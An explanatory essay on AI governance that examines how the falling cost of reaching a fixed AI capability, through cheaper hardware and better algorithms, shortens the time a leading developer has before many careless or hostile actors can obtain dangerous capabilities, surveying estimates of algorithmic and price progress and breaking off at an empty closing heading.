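# The falling cost of fixed AI capabilities and the leader's margin over many actors

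## What a lead is for, and whom the leader must stay ahead of

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. The frontier is the limit of what the best systems can do, and a developer leads when its system can do something no other developer's can. Such leads are temporary because another large company catches up, followed by smaller firms and university groups. In many cases, people can eventually run an equally capable system on their own equipment.

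The falling cost of AI is good news for most abilities, since it means cheaper translation and better software for everyone. But a system that can break into other people's computers, or coach a novice through making a pathogen, poses a different problem once thousands of strangers have it than when a single cautious company does. Whoever builds such a system first has some time to prepare. For some dangers, that time may end only when the ability becomes cheap enough for many others to have it, and the cost falls every year. Discussions of AI policy usually measure the time by the lead over the nearest rival, such as how many months the leading company is ahead of the second, or the United States is ahead of China. For these dangers, the nearest rival may be the wrong one to watch.

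### Leading, and what the time is for

"Lead" can mean several things. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, a critique of talk about a race with China, asks which capabilities a country would have to lead on, by how much and for how long. Anthropic distinguishes a lead in compute (computing power) from a lead in model intelligence, and a country can have a large lead in compute but a small one in model intelligence. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues for measuring the American lead over China in compute rather than in months of research, because as AI does more of the research, extra compute becomes the equivalent of extra researchers.

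Time is still the natural unit when the question is how long someone has to prepare. But it has to be measured at a fixed capability level, such as a given score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) or the ability to carry out one dangerous task from start to finish. The runner-up margin is the time between the leader reaching that level and the second developer reaching it. A company might have a year's margin in writing software and none in biology, so a single figure for "the lead" leaves out such differences.

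Bostrom (2017), a philosopher writing about openness in AI development, argues that a lead gives a developer time to make its system safe, apart from any financial benefit. Suppose that a way to control a very advanced system takes six months to design, build and test, and that this work can't start until the rest of the system is running. A team with a year's lead can do the work and still be first, but a team only three weeks ahead would have to give up its lead, perhaps to someone less careful. Bostrom adds that a safe system may be slower or weaker than an unsafe one (he imagines one that runs a hundred times slower), and that only a developer with enough of a lead can accept the slower system while it looks for something better.

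A leader can also use the time to protect other people. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, describe a "critical period" between when a large developer discovers a harmful capability and when many poorer groups can reproduce it. During that period, the developer can warn governments and use its stronger model to find software flaws before weaker models elsewhere can exploit them.

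Plans for avoiding an AI catastrophe assume very different amounts of time. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates that strong international cooperation would allow ten years of safety work and US government action one to three years, while a leading company acting alone would have only its lead of two to nine months. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks that people calling for a slowdown in 2023 had no good answer for how to use the extra time, because that year's models were too weak to teach researchers much. He has since changed his mind about slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment (the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies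 that achieving very low risk would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the US government to support work on the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, and notes that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

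These writers disagree a lot about the amount of time and who should secure it, but they all treat time as something a careful developer can use up. Where they name an event that ends it, it is usually the next company or country arriving. Whether many actors could end it instead depends on what models cost.

### What makes a capability cheaper

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer adjusts by running calculations over a large amount of data. Training compute is the number of computing operations this takes. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions from it, and each use also takes a little compute.

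Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, trace the falling cost of training to two sources. One is hardware price-performance, or how much computing a dollar buys, which improves as chipmakers release better chips. The other is algorithmic efficiency, or how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, which improves as researchers find better methods. The gains multiply, so if a dollar buys twice as many operations and a new method needs half as many to reach the same capability, the cost falls to a quarter.

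Actors can also avoid the cost of training altogether by using an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Some developers release their models this way, and Pilz and colleagues stress that developers cannot reverse a release because they no longer control the copies.

### Three costs that are easy to confuse

The claims that AI is getting more expensive and that it is getting cheaper can both be right, because they are usually about different things. Suppose a company spends $100 million to train the first model that can do a certain task. Three years later, the best model in the world costs $1 billion to train and can do far more, while a much smaller firm spends $4 million to train a model that does the original task equally well. The price of having the task done once has also fallen from several dollars to a few cents.

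The billion dollars is the cost of the best model, and it rises because leading developers keep spending more to get further. At that cost, the frontier may well be open to very few companies. To judge who can now match the frontier of three years earlier, one needs the $4 million figure instead, which is the cost of a fixed capability.

The few cents are the price of using a model. Training a large model costs far more than running it once. The essay *AI could defeat all of us combined* compares this difference to the one between what Microsoft spent to develop Windows and what one person spends to run it at home. The price of use matters to anyone who wants to do harm at scale, for instance by running thousands of copies of a model at once. Even when the price is low, a company that offers a model as an online service keeps some control over its use, because it can watch for misuse, refuse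 a request or close an account.

That changes when the user holds the weights. Someone with a downloaded or stolen copy pays only for inference, and no company can refuse their requests. An open release can therefore make a capability widely available in an afternoon, when falling training costs would have taken years to do so. The forum post *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* argues that North Korea, Iran or Russia may never train a model at the frontier, but each could put its hackers and its military to work with an open model one year behind it.

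Copying a capability is faster than training it, but copying requires somebody's consent or bad security. The falling cost of training matters because it lets capabilities spread without either. Heim and Pilz argue that this happens even when every leading developer keeps its models to itself, because others become able to build their own.

### The argument in steps

Put together, the reasoning runs as follows.

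1. One developer reaches a dangerous capability first, at great cost.
2. The cost of reaching that same capability then falls.
3. As the cost falls, more actors can pay it.
4. Some of those actors are careless or hostile.
5. The leader's useful time therefore ends when enough of them have arrived, whoever is second.

Steps 1 to 3 are empirical claims that people can check against budgets, test scores and release dates, but some are less certain than others. Dangerous capabilities should usually appear first in the most expensive models, but Heim and Pilz mention an exception. Specialised models that predict how a virus's proteins interact with its host could help a weapons programme and may need little training compute, in which case the large developers would get no head start. The fall in cost is an observation about the past, so planning around it also requires a forecast that it will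 continue.

The step from a lower cost to more actors needs the most care of the three, because an actor needs more than money. Pilz and colleagues point out that training a large model is a difficult engineering job and that access to compute doesn't guarantee a good result. A group that has money but no engineers may not gain the capability for years.

Step 4 requires judgement. Criminals and hostile governments certainly exist, but nobody can tell from the price of a capability how many of them want it and would use it. Bostrom argues that a large enough pool of teams near the frontier should contain at least one that is willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards, and that the larger the pool, the harder it is for its members to agree on restraint. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also starts from a world in which a sizable number of actors can build powerful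 AI. He thinks a company can improve the conduct of the others by showing that careful practices work and by attracting recruits who care about them, until competitors copy the practices. If he is right, a count of the actors who can afford a capability overstates the number of careless ones. However, his mechanism works on firms that compete for staff and customers, and it is hard to see how it would influence a criminal gang.

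Step 5 is mostly judgement, and depends heavily on what "enough" means. The diffusion frontier is the outer edge of the group able to obtain a capability at a given date. The diffusion margin is the time between the leader reaching the capability and the k-th actor being able to obtain it, where the analyst picks k to suit the threat. For a pathogen that spreads by itself, one reckless group would be too many, so k has to be small. For email fraud, which banks and the police already deal with in bulk, k could be in the thousands. Two people who agree on every fact about costs can still disagree about k, and so about how long the leader has.

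A reckless runner-up can end the useful time on the day it catches up, long before many other actors do. Even if the runner-up is as careful as the leader and the two agree to go slowly together, that time is still limited, because other actors keep getting closer for as long as the cost of a fixed capability keeps falling.

Some people reject the idea that more actors means more danger. Bostrom quotes Elon Musk, one of the founders of OpenAI, who held that the best defence against misuse of AI was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". Bostrom worries that whether this works may depend on the technology. If it became cheap to engineer a destructive microbe but remained ruinously expensive to guard against one, then in a world of many independent groups somebody would release one sooner or later, perhaps by accident. The danger from a fixed capability may still fall over time,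 because the leader will have stronger models by the time others reach that capability and may be able to use them to improve the defences against it.

The argument grew out of earlier writing about races. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled teams that can get ahead by skimping on safety. In the version where every team knows the others' abilities, the winner's caution depends on its lead over the second team. Economists still build such models. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn) finds that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed. Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, worried that very many people might become able to build dangerous artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human abilities across the board, before anyone could build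 a safe one. She suspected that the field was giving more thought to arms races among a few actors. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster, argued that time is limited because ever weaker actors, with an ever smaller share of the world's computing power, become able to build AGI, and that restraint among the powerful only delays this. Karnofsky (2022), in *Racing through a minefield*, described the leader's dilemma, in which moving too fast risks catastrophe and moving too slowly lets someone less cautious get ahead. None of these writers had a worked-out account of the costs. Pilz and colleagues supplied one in 2023 by taking a framework that Tucker and colleagues had built in 2020 for AI systems that need less and less data, and applying it to developers' spending on compute.

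## How fast the cost of a fixed capability falls

Better hardware and better methods, the two sources of falling cost that Pilz and colleagues identified, fit into one short formula. If the first developer spent C₀ to reach a capability level, the cost of reaching the same level t years later is

C(t) = C₀ / (a × h)^t

Here a and h are the factors by which algorithmic efficiency and hardware price-performance, respectively, improve each year. If better methods cut the required compute to a third each year, a is 3. If a dollar buys 30% more computing each year, h is 1.3.

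Suppose the first model cost $100 million to train. With these values the cost drops by a factor of 3.9 a year, so a follower would pay about $26 million after one year, $6.6 million after two and $1.7 million after three. An actor with a fixed budget B would have to wait ln(C₀/B) / ln(a × h) years, which is 3.4 years for a group with $1 million.

Most of the disagreement is about a. The table keeps h at 1.3 and varies a across roughly the range that researchers consider possible.

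| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency (a) | Cost after one year | Cost after three years | Years until $1 million is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $38 million | $5.7 million | 4.8 |
| 3 | $26 million | $1.7 million | 3.4 |
| 10 | $7.7 million | $46,000 | 1.8 |
| 20 | $3.8 million | $5,700 | 1.4 |
| 200 | $380,000 | $6 | 0.8 |

The $6 figure is not credible, because the formula assumes that the same yearly gain continues indefinitely and covers only compute, not engineers, data or failed attempts. The last column is more useful. It shows a wait of between ten months and almost five years, depending on a number that researchers have struggled to measure.

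OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train its language model GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, Andrej Karpathy's small open project nanochat trained a model that matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) roughly splits this 600-fold fall into four factors: 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from software tuned to the chips and 8× from better training data. The total fall averages about 2.5× a year. With h at 1.3, a is just under 2, slightly below the lowest value in the table. But GPT-2 was tiny by current standards, so methods that help more at larger scale may have had little effect at its size.

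### Catching up with the frontier and moving it

People use "algorithmic progress" to mean two different rates. The catch-up rate is the factor by which the minimum training compute needed to match an existing capability falls each year. Progress at the frontier is how much more capability the leading developers get from the compute they have because their methods have improved.

Researchers can calculate the catch-up rate from release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. Frontier progress is harder to measure because it requires estimating how much compute a developer using 2012 methods would have needed to match today's best models. Nobody has tried to match them that way, so researchers train small models with old methods and extrapolate.

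Aaron Scher, an AI governance researcher who drew this distinction in December 2025, gives several reasons why the two rates can differ. A follower knows that the capability is possible and may know roughly how the leader achieved it. It can also train its own model on the outputs of the leader's stronger one, a method called distillation. A newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher model, BERT, with about 3% of the training compute. This helped anyone who wanted a model like BERT, but it did not help produce a better one.

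Only the catch-up rate measures diffusion. If the best models stopped improving tomorrow, smaller developers would still find cheaper ways to match them, and more and more would succeed. A leader could also discover a much better method and keep it secret, which would advance the frontier without changing how far other developers were from existing frontier capabilities.

### Estimates for training

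The most quoted figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or roughly 3× a year. They studied pre-training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Their estimate leaves out post-training, which leading developers now use heavily to teach models to follow instructions or to reason at length before answering. So 3× a year was probably always too low an estimate of how fast a capability gets cheaper overall.

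It's hard to say how much too low. The pre-training estimates collected in Epoch AI's post have error bars from 1.1× to 300× a year. Developers often don't disclose how much compute they used, and models outgrow benchmarks too quickly for anyone to follow one test over a long period. Some of the statistical models also assume that all labs have equally good methods at any given time, which is plainly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make one published growth rate up to nine times too high. The post's own best guess, including post-training, is around 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×.

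Even a gain of 10× a year looks odd over a long period, because it implies a million-fold gain in efficiency between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later and is built in a fairly similar way. The post suggests that better data explains much of the gain, because developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text and text written by other models. Byrnes thinks that improvements to the core learning algorithm have raised efficiency by less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year, not counting the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

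Amodei guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about 4× a year, which over seven years would be 16,000×. Byrnes also suspects that some of this is double counting. For example, if a company buys chips that can do cheaper, less precise arithmetic and its engineers rework their software to use it, the company might call the saving algorithmic progress, while an outsider comparing chip prices would call it hardware progress. Putting both figures into the formula would count the same saving twice.

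Scher tried to measure the catch-up rate directly for models released between 2023 and 2025. He took training compute from Epoch AI's database and measured capability with the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The index averaged ten benchmarks at the time. He set a threshold every five points on the index. For each threshold, he picked out the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The slope of the line is the catch-up rate at that level.

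The median across the levels was 16× a year, and an average that gave more weight to the levels Scher trusted was about 60×. Ho and colleagues had run almost the same calculation in an appendix to a 2025 paper. They found rates from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×, and judged the method unreliable. Scher disagreed with that judgment because the method they preferred used only twelve models from three generations of Meta's Llama.

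Scher's individual results are erratic. At 45 points, the line gives a rate of almost 30,000× a year. It starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less. Nobody had improved the methods tenfold in that week. Removing Grok 3 still leaves a rate of more than 3,000× a year, which is also implausible. Scher's forecast for the next year was 20×, close to the median, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. These three figures are in the fourth, first and last rows of the table above.

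### Shah's objections and where they led

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought that most of Scher's result came from two models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B. Both had a reputation for being trained with large amounts of compute to make up for weak methods. A follower can easily beat a model that uses compute inefficiently, so Shah wanted separate figures for catching up with Grok or Llama and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

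When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. Shah accepted that his claim was wrong but pointed out that the change in the average was sizeable for dropping two data points. Scher also acknowledged that the database lacks good compute estimates for many closed models. If it had included OpenAI's o1, that model would have reached Grok 3's level first, and plausibly with less compute, which would have made the line at that level less steep.

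Shah's wider worry was the spread of the results. Some versions of the analysis gave rates barely above 1× at one level and in the thousands or far higher at another, and small choices about which models to include seemed to matter too much. Scher replied that the spread rules out confidence in any particular number, which is why his interval was so wide, but that most of the results were still well above the 3× he used to believe. That seems right if the spread is noise, which can make the size of an effect uncertain even when the effect is real. The reply would be weak if all the results were biased in the same direction, which is what Shah's remaining objections were about.

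One concern was that developers tune newer models to do well on benchmarks. If a small new model matches a big old one on the tests but performs worse in ordinary use, the tests overstate the saving in compute. Shah added that test questions may leak into training data over time, although he doubted that this was a big factor. Scher accepted both as real limitations.

The other objection concerned reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. They can match an older model with less training because they do more computing each time someone uses them, so part of the cost has moved from training to inference. Scher had counted only training, and at first he didn't see the problem, because the transformer had also made later models cheaper to train and that was considered progress. Shah replied that training compute used to be a good stand-in for total cost but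 no longer is.

Scher thinks inference rarely costs enough to stop anyone, and cites a study in which language models developed working exploits for software flaws at about $24 each. Shah agreed that the tasks models could do in late 2025 were cheap, but he did not think those tasks were close to catastrophic, and he thought running costs did matter for the hardest economically useful work of the time. Neither could settle the disagreement with the data they had, because it depends on how much computing a really dangerous task will take when a model first manages it.

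Scher and Shah ended up closer than they had started. Shah agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up progress, and both made a forecast based on DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 after about 3.8 × 10²⁴ training operations. They forecast the least compute anyone would need to score 65 a year later. Scher's forecast was 1.9 × 10²³ operations, a 20-fold reduction. Shah's was 3 × 10²³, a reduction of about 13×, with a narrower interval. Scher called the two forecasts quite similar.

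Shah still thought a forecast about index scores would overstate real catch-up progress. They roughly agreed on how fast the compute needed for a fixed score falls, but disagreed about how much of that fall a user would notice, which matters more for diffusion.

### The price of an answer

Inference costs are easier to study than training costs because companies publish their prices per token, a chunk of text about the size of a short word. Epoch AI estimated early on that the price per token for a given benchmark result had fallen by between 9× and 900× a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. For GPT-4's level on a set of PhD-level science questions, the price had fallen by 40× a year.

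The trouble with prices per token is that newer models use more tokens. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore worked out what it cost to run a whole benchmark, by multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest price on offer at the time. Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted the equation

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × score + β₂ × t

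with the score on a logit scale, which stretches the differences near 0% and 100%. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in price at a constant score. In natural logarithms, a β₂ of −1.67 means that the price falls 5.3-fold a year.

The cost of achieving a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test in physics, chemistry and biology, fell by an estimated 2.4× to 11.5× a year (90% interval). For a set of competition mathematics problems, it fell 11.7× a year. The estimates are summarised as a range of 5× to 10× a year. These figures come from models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Across all models, the cost fell more slowly, by almost a factor of two.

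Some of the fall in price comes from competition and cheaper hardware rather than better methods. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any company with the chips can offer, so nobody can charge much more than the computing costs. On both tests, their price fell by a little under 5× a year. Dividing by the gain in hardware left about 3×. Gundlach and colleagues treated that gain as a 30% yearly fall in cost, a factor of 1.43. Byrnes reads Epoch AI's figure as a 30% yearly rise in what a dollar buys, a factor of 1.3, which would leave closer to 3.5×.

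This 3× happens to match the old estimate for pre-training, but the two figures measure different things, so neither confirms the other. Byrnes thinks the inference figure is about right and mostly reflects distillation: as the biggest models improve, so do the small ones that learn from them, and small models are cheap to run.

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, found a faster fall. The lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill had dropped about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13× a year. The report's summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), compares two models that could score 75% on GPQA Diamond. A new OpenAI reasoning model did so in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so just under 18 months later for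 0.04 cents.

That example works out to more than 80× a year, far above the average. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a performance level falls fastest when the level is new, at 75× a year, and slows to 4.7× a year two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors reach it too. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern, with prices falling 31× a year at the highest scores on GPQA Diamond and 1.7× a year at the lowest.

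So the formula's constant rate fits prices poorly over more than a year or so. If the slowdown from 75× to 4.7× is steady, the price falls by a factor of about 350 over two years, while extending the first rate would predict a factor of more than 5,000. The steep early fall still matters a great deal for the leader's useful time, because that is when the leader would be trying to prepare.

The strongest evidence against such fast declines is Zhu's (2026) *The Price of Intelligence*. Zhu built the kind of index that economists use for computers, which relates price to quality across everything on sale and measures how the price of constant quality changes. The index used 21,024 posted prices and a capability scale fitted to thousands of benchmark scores. It fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, or by a factor of 1.7 a year, compared with Roodman's 13. From January to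 July 2026 it didn't fall at all.

Most of the gap probably comes from which models each method counts. Zhu's index covers the whole market, including expensive models that people still buy, whereas Roodman and Gundlach et al. track the cheapest models that are good enough. Tracking the cheapest models suits the question of diffusion better, because someone acquiring a capability for the first time can choose the cheapest option. But this difference doesn't explain the whole gap, since even the cheapest models in Zhu's data fell in price more slowly than those in the other studies.

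Zhu also tested whether the price of a completed task had fallen, but could not establish that it had. This result is limited evidence because the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu applied to all the earlier months, and covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's frontier of cheapest models.

More worryingly, six of the nine benchmarks that Zhu could check showed signs that models had been trained on the questions. Leaving those six out hardly changed the ranking of the models, but under two of Zhu's three ways of handling measurement error it cut the yearly decline in the logarithm of price by 0.40 to 0.51. The headline decline is only 0.51. Shah had raised the reason: a cheap new model that was trained on the test questions can appear to match an expensive old one when it is somewhat worse, so the price of the same capability seems to have fallen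 further than it has. Shah guessed that this effect was small, but for prices it may be large.

### Who pays for training and who pays for use

The rate that matters to an actor depends on what it pays for. A government or company that wants its own model, without anyone's permission, pays for training, and the catch-up rate determines how long it waits. A criminal with a downloaded model pays only to run it, and a customer of an online service pays the listed price.

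Training and running costs can even move in opposite directions. Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released seven and a half months apart. The newer one took about a tenth as much compute to train and did better on the tests. But it was more expensive to use, because it cost about the same per token and wrote far more tokens in each answer.

The running cost matters more when an attacker operates at scale. The difference between $24 and $240 hardly matters to someone who needs one working exploit, but it does to a gang that wants to attack a hundred thousand targets. A high running cost may also protect people for a while when a capability is new. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks was rising by 3× to 18× a year, even as every fixed level became cheaper. Small groups might therefore be unable to afford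 the newest capabilities even if they had the model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that this protection may not last, since the cost of reaching the same level soon falls.

Listed prices also reflect business decisions. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's summary, Nils Lehr asked how much of the fall in prices was due to investors covering the companies' losses. Such a subsidy helps customers but not a group running its own copy of a model on its own chips, so the drop in listed prices may overstate how quickly costs fall for people whom no company can supervise.

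Estimates of the catch-up rate have a similar bias. The models that set the records for low training compute come from some of the best engineering teams, such as those at DeepSeek and Alibaba. Their compute bill doesn't include salaries, failed runs or data, and Epoch AI's newsletter reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data-related costs. Some of the cheap models also learned from expensive ones that their developers could access. The catch-up rate therefore reflects what a very capable follower needs. A less capable group would have to wait longer or use somebody else's model, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months to a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues.

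### From test scores to dangerous tasks

These studies measured the cost of reaching a given score on science questions, mathematics, programming and chess puzzles. None measured the cost of a dangerous capability, so applying their results to hacking or biological weapons is partly a guess.

A test score is an average over separate questions, while a dangerous task usually takes many steps in a row. Suppose a model gets each step right 75% of the time and can't detect or correct its mistakes. It will finish a ten-step task about 6% of the time. At 95% a step, it will finish about 60% of the time. A cheap model that scores only slightly below an expensive one on a test could therefore be much less dangerous, and the 97% of BERT's abilities that DistilBERT kept might not include the ones an attacker needs. But an attacker who can check the result can try again. Checking is often possible with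 software, where an exploit either works or doesn't, and much harder with a pathogen.

Costs also fall at different rates for different abilities. Roodman and Bye found declines of 7× to 10× a year for games and 16× to 19× for mathematics. *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that the cost on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, barely changed for a long stretch and then dropped sharply in mid-2026. A dangerous capability on the same course would stay expensive for a year or more and then become cheap within months, so a government watching its price would get very little warning.

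Developers have strong commercial reasons to make mathematics and programming cheap, but not pathogen design, so the cost of biological capabilities could fall more slowly than the benchmarks suggest. This concern applies less to hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. But the evidence is thinnest for programming. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software faults, Gundlach and colleagues had only 13 data points for their main estimate, which was that the price falls by a factor of 4.7 a year. The 90% interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the data are compatible with either a rapid fall in price or a slight rise.

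## Who gains most when AI becomes cheaper

Cheaper computing and better methods also benefit the leading companies. When the cost of a fixed capability falls, a small group can afford something it couldn't before, and the leader can get a stronger model for the same money. A capability can therefore spread to many actors while the leader stays as far ahead of them as before. Whether the leader keeps that margin depends on how much each actor gains from the same improvements.

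### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues set this out as a small formal model. A developer invests i dollars in training compute. Hardware price-performance, f_h, converts the dollars into a number of operations, and algorithmic efficiency, f_a, converts the operations into performance, p:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Compute investment efficiency is the rate at which dollars convert into AI performance. Because chips and methods both improve, the same investment yields higher performance next year than this year.

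Performance here means something researchers can measure directly, such as how well a language model predicts the next word. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as finding a fault in a program. In the formal model, a capability appears once performance passes a threshold. Capabilities can appear abruptly even though performance tends to improve smoothly, and they are harder to predict.

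Better chips or methods reduce the cost of reaching a given level of performance, which is the access effect. They also increase the performance that a given budget can buy, which is the performance effect. Training a program to classify images in ImageNet, a standard test, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. People with $5 to spend could then reach that accuracy, and people with $1,000 could try for higher accuracy.

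Pilz and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large investor gains the capability first, then the company and finally the individual. By then, the large investor has new capabilities that the others lack. The example assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from new chips and methods, and that actors use only models they trained themselves.

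### A large budget and a small one

Suppose a leader spends $100 million on each new model and a small group spends $1 million. As in the earlier example, better methods and cheaper hardware multiply what a dollar buys by 3.9 every year. The table shows what each budget buys, measured by what it would have cost in year 0.

| Year | Leader's $100 million buys | Small group's $1 million buys |
|---|---|---|
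| 0 | $100 million | $1 million |
| 1 | $390 million | $3.9 million |
| 2 | $1.5 billion | $15 million |
| 3 | $5.9 billion | $59 million |
| 4 | $23 billion | $231 million |

The small group matches the leader's original model after about 3.4 years. By then the leader can train a model that would have cost $10 billion in year 0, which is still 100 times what the small group's model would have cost that year. The small group is still 3.4 years behind.

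If faster progress made each dollar go 13 times further every year, the ratio would stay at 100 to 1 but the delay would shrink to 1.8 years. The leader would keep the same relative advantage over the small group, but would have about half as long to prepare before the group matched any particular model. People who disagree about whether cheaper AI erodes the leader's advantage can both be right if one is thinking about time and the other about relative strength.

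In practice, budgets also grow. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest investors double their spending on training every two years. If the leader does this and the small group doesn't, the leader's model in year four costs $400 million, and the group needs 4.4 years to match it. The leader may also have better methods. OpenAI published the architecture and training details of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Google, Meta and Amazon design some of their own chips, which probably cost their internal teams less than outside customers pay. These advantages lengthen the small group's wait, although employees who change companies take some of the methods with them.

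A leader with 100 times as much compute as its rivals doesn't necessarily have a noticeably better model. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a developer that spent heavily on the task today would gain almost nothing. When performance is near its ceiling, the performance effect fades while the access effect continues, and smaller actors catch up. But if a small improvement in performance produces a new capability, a modest lead can give the leader a temporary monopoly. The formal model doesn't establish which case is more typical, because Pilz and colleagues drew their curves without claiming any particular slope.

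### Improvements that favour large budgets

In the worked case, every new method cut costs by the same factor for everyone. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, doubt that methods work this way. They call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent if it helps large training runs but does little for small ones, or even harms them. Other researchers call the second kind scale-dependent improvements. An advance is usually measured by its compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs to reach some level of performance divided by the compute the new method needs. With a gain of 3, the new method needs a third as much compute.

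To test the distinction, they trained small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, adding one technique at a time. Three techniques they had classed as compute-independent gave a combined gain of 3.5× in the smaller model and 1.8× in the larger. Two they had classed as compute-dependent made training the smaller model less efficient (0.67× and 0.52×) and the larger only slightly less efficient (0.93× and 0.96×).

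This is weak evidence for the distinction, because neither compute-dependent technique saved any compute at either size, and two sizes this close together can't establish a trend. The drop from 3.5× to 1.8× also suggests that some supposedly neutral techniques help small developers more than large ones.

Better evidence comes from a comparison of two designs for language models. The LSTM, the standard design until about 2017, works through a text one token after another. The transformer, which replaced it, processes all the tokens at once. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, wanted to know where a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency had come from, which is what Ho and colleagues' estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. (Hans Gundlach also led the study of benchmark prices described earlier.)

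Gundlach and colleagues began with a small modern transformer and removed its refinements one at a time. None was worth as much as 4×, and most were worth far less. Four whose separate effects multiply to about 3.6× were worth only 1.3× when removed together. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T because nothing else fits it. Testing refinements one at a time therefore makes each look more important than it was. Even with generous allowances for what they couldn't test, the total at this scale stayed under 100×.

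The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes on the same web text and compared the compute each needed to reach the same error. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient at about 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at about 10¹⁷, near the top of their range. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a research group's commentary on the results, gives the second figure as 28 times. Extending the trend gives 91 times for the training runs of 2017, when the transformer appeared, and several hundred times for those of 2023.

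The benefit of dividing compute better also depends on scale. Developers can use compute for a bigger model or for more training text, and an influential early rule put too much into the model. A corrected rule, known as Chinchilla scaling, made almost no difference at around 10²⁰ operations but gave a nearly 10× gain on the largest runs.

Altogether, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of 21,400× between 2017 and 2025 for a developer whose compute grew along with the frontier. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 91% of that, measured on a logarithmic scale. Forethought calculates that a developer who stayed at 10¹⁸ operations throughout would have gained only 155×. That works out to about 3.5× a year for the growing developer and 1.9× for the one that stood still, although both had the same published methods. (The paper's own text mentions 20× for 10¹⁸ operations,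 which is hard to reconcile with its finding that the transformer alone is worth 26× on smaller runs.)

In the revised figures from November 2026, the transformer's measured gain rises from 7.9× to 29×, and its estimated value in 2017 is about 77×. The total gain by 2023 is 3,360×, about half the original estimate, and ranges from 485× to 35,860× under different assumptions. Scale-dependent changes still account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The direction of the result has held up, but its size is very uncertain. The experiments stop about five orders of magnitude short of the 2023 runs, and LSTMs might have done better with enough tuning, since few people have tried to make them work well at large scale.

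### How much longer followers have to wait

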